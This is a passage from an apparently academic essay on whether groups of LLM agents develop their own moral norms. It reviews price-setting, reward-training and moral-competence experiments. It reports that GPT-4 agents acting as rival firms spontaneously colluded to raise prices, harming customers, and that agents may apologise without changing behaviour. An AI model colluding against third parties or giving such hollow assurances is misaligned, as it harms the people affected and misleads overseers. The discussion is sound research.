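2. The prompt, the payoffs, the rules of interaction and the models' training do not fix these verdicts and rules in advance.
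3. The verdicts and rules are moral judgments and not mere statistical shifts.
4. So some of the group's moral judgments are its own.

The evidence for premise 1 is good in some cases. Discussion made agents more willing to accept direct harm to one person (the utilitarian boost), and populations playing the naming game settled on words that their members did not favour when alone. The evidence is weaker for rules. Agents in the simulated fisheries wrote their own laws, but researchers seldom asked a lone agent what law it would write, so a group may only have adopted what any member would have proposed.

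Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because a verdict can be new to every member of a group and still follow from training. In large naming-game populations, the model's habits and random pairing were enough to determine the winning word, even when agents had no initial preference for it. In small populations, chance pairings could decide it instead. The winning word came from training or luck, not from judgment. Defending the argument requires cases in which agents change their verdict because they encounter a good reason to, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3.

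### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation does not show that agents make moral judgments, because they can cooperate against other people. In *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), two agents running on a 2023 version of GPT-4 acted as rival firms selling the same product. The prompt instructed each firm to maximise its profit, without suggesting cooperation or using leading phrases such as "price war". In every round, the firms set prices at the same time and then learned how much they had sold.

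At a price of 6, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. The cartel price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, was 8. In the run that Wu and colleagues present in detail, firms that could not communicate settled at about 7 by round 400. Within 30 rounds, firms that could exchange messages on any topic were discussing how to raise prices together, and their prices ended up near 8. When the researchers cut off the messages after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7 and 8.

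A small example shows who pays. Suppose a unit costs 4 to make and each seller may charge 6 or 8. Eighty customers value the product at 10 and twenty value it at 7. Each customer buys one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is below their valuation, and sellers with equal prices split the customers evenly.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
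| Both charge 6 | 100 | 100 | 340 | 540 |
| A charges 6, B charges 8 | 200 | 0 | 340 | 540 |
| Both charge 8 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 480 |

The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 8 is the cooperative move. When the sellers raise their prices together, they gain 120 and the customers lose 180. The other 60 is lost because twenty customers no longer buy the product, even though they would have paid more than it costs to make.

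Wu and colleagues count cooperation as spontaneous only if it does not come from instructions, prior knowledge or alignment training. They argue that agents with prior knowledge of collusion would have sought the best price from the start, whereas these agents took about 200 rounds to reach it. But a seller can know that rivals profit by raising prices together and still need many rounds to learn which price is most profitable and whether its rival will stick to it. Shaojie Tang, one of Wu's co-authors, says in a university news report (Richter 2025, *Robot teamups*) that the approach lets researchers see whether an agent "can think on its own". Even if it can, working out how to make more money is different from judging how a seller should treat its customers.

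Programs simpler than LLMs also collude. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 experiment in which pricing algorithms learned through reinforcement to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Researchers could test for moral judgment in the LLM version by changing only the product, such as from party balloons to insulin, and checking whether the sellers show more restraint.

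### Top-down rules and bottom-up learning

Researchers were studying how to give artificial agents morals before LLMs existed. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) discuss strategies for building agents that act as if they were moral agents. Wallach and Allen divide the field into three approaches, according to a review of their later book, *Moral Machines*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Top-down approaches program an ethical theory directly into the machine, bottom-up approaches use machine learning or artificial evolution, and hybrids combine the two.

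A top-down designer of the room-booking agents might write a rule that a medical emergency outranks any booking, while a bottom-up designer might train them on thousands of past disputes and how people resolved them. Delphi, a system described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), took the bottom-up approach with 1.7 million human annotations. Wallach (2007) reports a different idea, that evolution hardwired some human moral tendencies and that engineers might evolve them again in software. Selection among agents in the donation game is a modest version of that idea.

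Each approach has a weakness. Top-down designers must first choose a moral theory, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out, and people disagree about which one is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that bottom-up learning can confuse what people do with what they ought to do. If interns lost most past disputes over rooms, an agent could learn from those cases that interns should lose.

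Three current approaches are all hybrids. One is to write down principles, as Anthropic did in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic sets the principles, but the model learns to apply them in training, so they do not work like code. *Governing AI through character* (2026) argues that many of Anthropic's judgments enter when the company chooses principles, prompts and thresholds. Claude has some discretion to disagree or to refuse harmful requests, but other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment.

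Another approach is to reward moral behaviour in training. The designers choose what counts as moral, and the agent learns by trial and error how to achieve it.

In the third approach, leaving norms to interaction, agents still start with everything they learned in training, even though this approach seems the most bottom-up. Designers can also set the direction of a discussion. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models through deliberation with one another towards an objective called Collective Agency, which the designers define in terms of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. In all of these approaches, someone has shaped the group's values, so premise 2 is false if it means that training had no influence. It could still be true if training leaves several moral outcomes open and the group's own reasoning selects one.

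### Training on moral rewards

Moral rewards are a good place to study what training puts into an agent, because the designers state the values as formulas. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from 2024, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model would be less likely to recall a textbook answer. They compared several rewards, including these three:

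- The selfish reward is the agent's own payoff.
- The deontological reward is −3 if the agent defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.

Agents trained on the selfish reward learned to defect when playing against tit-for-tat, much as reward training had made agents greedy in other experiments. Agents trained on the deontological reward almost never broke their rule. They also learned to cooperate with partners that had defected, although the reward did not favour this. Agents trained on the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate. When Tennant and colleagues switched selfish agents to a moral reward halfway through training, the agents partly unlearned their selfish strategy.

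The researchers then tested the agents on four other games, with new names for the moves. The deontological agents still almost always kept their rule. The utilitarian agents cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where defecting would sometimes have earned the pair more. The training game explains this, because cooperating in it always raises the joint payoff, from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. Training on this game alone therefore rewards "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" equally, and the agents seem to have learned the simpler habit of always cooperating.

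In the price example, the utilitarian and deontological rewards would both favour the cartel. The utilitarian reward counts only the players, so each seller would get 320 when both charge 8 and 200 when both charge 6. A utilitarian who also counted the customers would prefer the lower price, with its total of 540. The deontological reward would discourage undercutting a seller that charged 8 in the previous round, because that is defecting against a cooperator. This problem doesn't affect the original experiment, because the Prisoner's Dilemma has no customers, but designers would need to decide who else matters before reusing the same rewards in a market.

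*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the agents had learned anything general, and that the method ignores how an agent reasons. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) partly answers the first objection. A model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. The reduction occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, not on two-player games of reciprocity, and only if the complexity of the games suited the model. Tennant et al., in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, acknowledge that predefined rewards are simple and inflexible, and propose combining them with rewards learned from users.

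### Norms without human psychology

A group's norms might have come from human text even if designers neither wrote nor rewarded them. Anagnou and Salge's paper on machine normativity offers a way to investigate this. They object to definitions of a norm that require human capacities, such as shared intentions or beliefs about others' beliefs. Under such a definition, researchers can find norms only where machine psychology overlaps with human psychology, and the overlap may be small. Animal behaviour researchers have made the same complaint about their field.

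Anagnou and Salge therefore define a norm by what a group does, and derive three tests:

- **Regularity.** Members' behaviour becomes more alike.
- **Social maintenance.** The regularity depends, or once depended, on members' power to reward or punish one another. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the only waterhole, the landscape explains the pattern.
- **Multiple equilibria.** Similar groups can settle on different regularities. Stock traders who race to react faster than their rivals do influence one another, but every such market ends up at the highest speed that technology allows.

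The pricing algorithms from 2020 seem to meet all three criteria. Their prices stabilised, price wars punished deviations, and 1,000 runs with identical settings ended at various prices. A cartel can therefore have a norm that is its own in a fairly strong sense. The definition helps to show whether a norm belongs to a group, but it does not address whether the norm is moral, and Anagnou and Salge do not claim that it does.

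The social maintenance test requires a stake, meaning something that agents act as if they care about. The prompt can supply a stake, such as points, or training can leave what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated stake. In one experiment they discuss, a model often gave up a correct answer when the prompt listed other participants who all gave the same wrong one. Those participants were only text and could not reward or punish the model. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, sharply reduced this conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that the conformity came from pretraining. The model reproduced a habit that people had maintained among themselves, although nobody was maintaining it in the experiment. The safety warnings on Moltbook could also come from training, though post-training is the more likely source there.

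### Right answers and right reasons

For premise 3, it matters why an agent gives a verdict. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in *Nature* for testing moral competence. Co-author Joshua May explained to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, that moral competence means producing morally appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations, while moral performance only requires producing the answers. For example, a student who copies the right answers performs well without being competent.

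One obstacle is that models' training data already includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the resulting "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. May and colleagues therefore want dilemmas that no model has seen, and they offer one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Another obstacle is brittleness. Some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

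A competent judge must also tell relevant details from irrelevant ones. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. The proposed tests would vary both kinds of detail. Morality also differs between cultures, a difficulty no test can remove, so the researchers suggest that evaluations may need to be specific to each culture.

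*Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 review of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that evaluations of models' ethical judgment focus too much on verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) is an exception, because it scores how well models identify, weigh and combine the morally relevant features of a case.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Most adults reason at stage 4, which stresses law and social order. The models' explanations clustered at stages 5 and 6, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles, almost regardless of the dilemma. Some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. The paper suggests that the models are imitating moral language. The best evidence for this is the uniformity of their reasons, since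 a model that responded to the details of each case should not always give the same kind of reason. The mismatch between reasons and choices is weaker evidence, because people also give lofty reasons for selfish choices.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favourable, arguing that the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It recommends that sceptics try their own moral problems on a capable model. This is a fair challenge to anyone who has tried only weak models, but a good facsimile of moral reasoning would also produce an impressive conversation. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he allows that "future AI systems might" be.

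The standard counts against some of the verdicts that agents reach together. Speaking order is irrelevant to blame, yet it strongly affected agents' verdicts on Reddit disputes. The utilitarian boost is harder to classify. Agents may have come to give more weight to the lives at stake, which is a relevant consideration, or they may just have echoed one another's sympathy. The experiments so far cannot show whether Premise 3 holds for the boost.

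### The objection from upbringing

People also get their morals from others. A child learns from parents and neighbours that it is wrong to jump a queue, and we usually treat the adult's judgment as their own. *Is Morality a Gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) examines what nature, nurture and culture each contribute to moral development. If learned morals can be a person's own, it seems unfair to require a group of agents to form its morals independently of training before they count as its own.

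This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a value must be original to be one's own. The best reply is Anagnou and Salge's point that parents, peers and reputation keep acting on people's norms throughout life, whereas a model answering a single prompt has inherited a tendency that nobody around it maintains. A person who was taught that interns should always give way can see the interns' frustration, hear their complaints and change. When other agents complain, an agent's weights usually stay the same, and it retains what it learned from the complaint only as long as the harness keeps a record.

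The reply applies to how most agents run now, and designers could change that by giving agents lasting memories and the power to reward or sanction one another. A fairer version of premise 2, based on the reply, would be that the group's own history changes its members' moral verdicts in ways training alone would not have, and that the members keep or revise those verdicts in response to reasons. Experiments could test both parts.

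### Experiments that could separate the sources

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show which stage a tendency comes from. In the naming game, a collective bias appeared even in a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained. The same comparison could test whether post-training is the main cause of the utilitarian boost. If discussion shifted a purely pretrained model's ratings just as much, post-training could not be the main cause. Purely pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so researchers might have to present the discussion as a transcript for them to continue. Even if the shift did appear, it would not show that the group created the tendency, because pretraining data includes a lot of human moral argument.

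Altering the moral content of the training data would be a stronger test. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, found that six models from 2024 reasoned about ethics in largely similar ways, and attribute the remaining differences to post-training. But they assume, without being able to check, that all six were trained on nearly the same text. They hope to study how particular sources, such as religious literature, affect a model's ethics.

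To apply this to groups, a researcher could train two small models on the same text, but remove every passage about queues, turns and first come, first served from one model's copy. Groups running on each model would then share the meeting rooms. If both kinds of group arrived at first come, first served, the rule would probably come partly from the problem they faced together. If only the groups trained on the full text did, they probably retrieved the rule from their training. The main difficulties are that a filter would miss some of the many ways people express the idea, and that a model small enough to train twice may be too weak to hold a useful discussion.

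Researchers can use unfamiliar dilemmas to test whether discussion makes agents more responsive to reasons. Suppose a team asks for a room that another team has booked. The researcher varies one relevant detail, whether someone will be hurt if the team has to wait, and one irrelevant detail, the colour of the booking on the calendar. Agents rate the request alone and again after discussion. If discussion makes the ratings depend more on the injury and less on the colour, it has improved the agents' judgment in at least one respect. If it raises every rating by a point regardless of the details, it has made the agents more favourable to the request but no more responsive to reasons. A control in which each agent reconsiders alone for the same amount of time would show whether any improvement depends on hearing from other agents.

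The most direct test of a group's own contribution is whether its norm carries over to new cases. A researcher could start many groups on the same model under the same conditions and let each make its own rules for the rooms. Some groups might give priority to the most urgent need, and others to the earliest booking. The researcher would then introduce a shared printer that no rule mentions. If the "urgent need" groups gave the printer to the most urgent job 90% of the time and the "earliest booking" groups did so 20% of the time, training could not explain the gap, because all the agents have the same weights.

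The agents would need a record of their earlier arguments without the wording of the rule, which they might just copy. If every group initially chose the same rule, that would suggest the rule came from the model or the set-up. The researcher should also record who gets the printer, because Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologise and promise to change without changing what they do.
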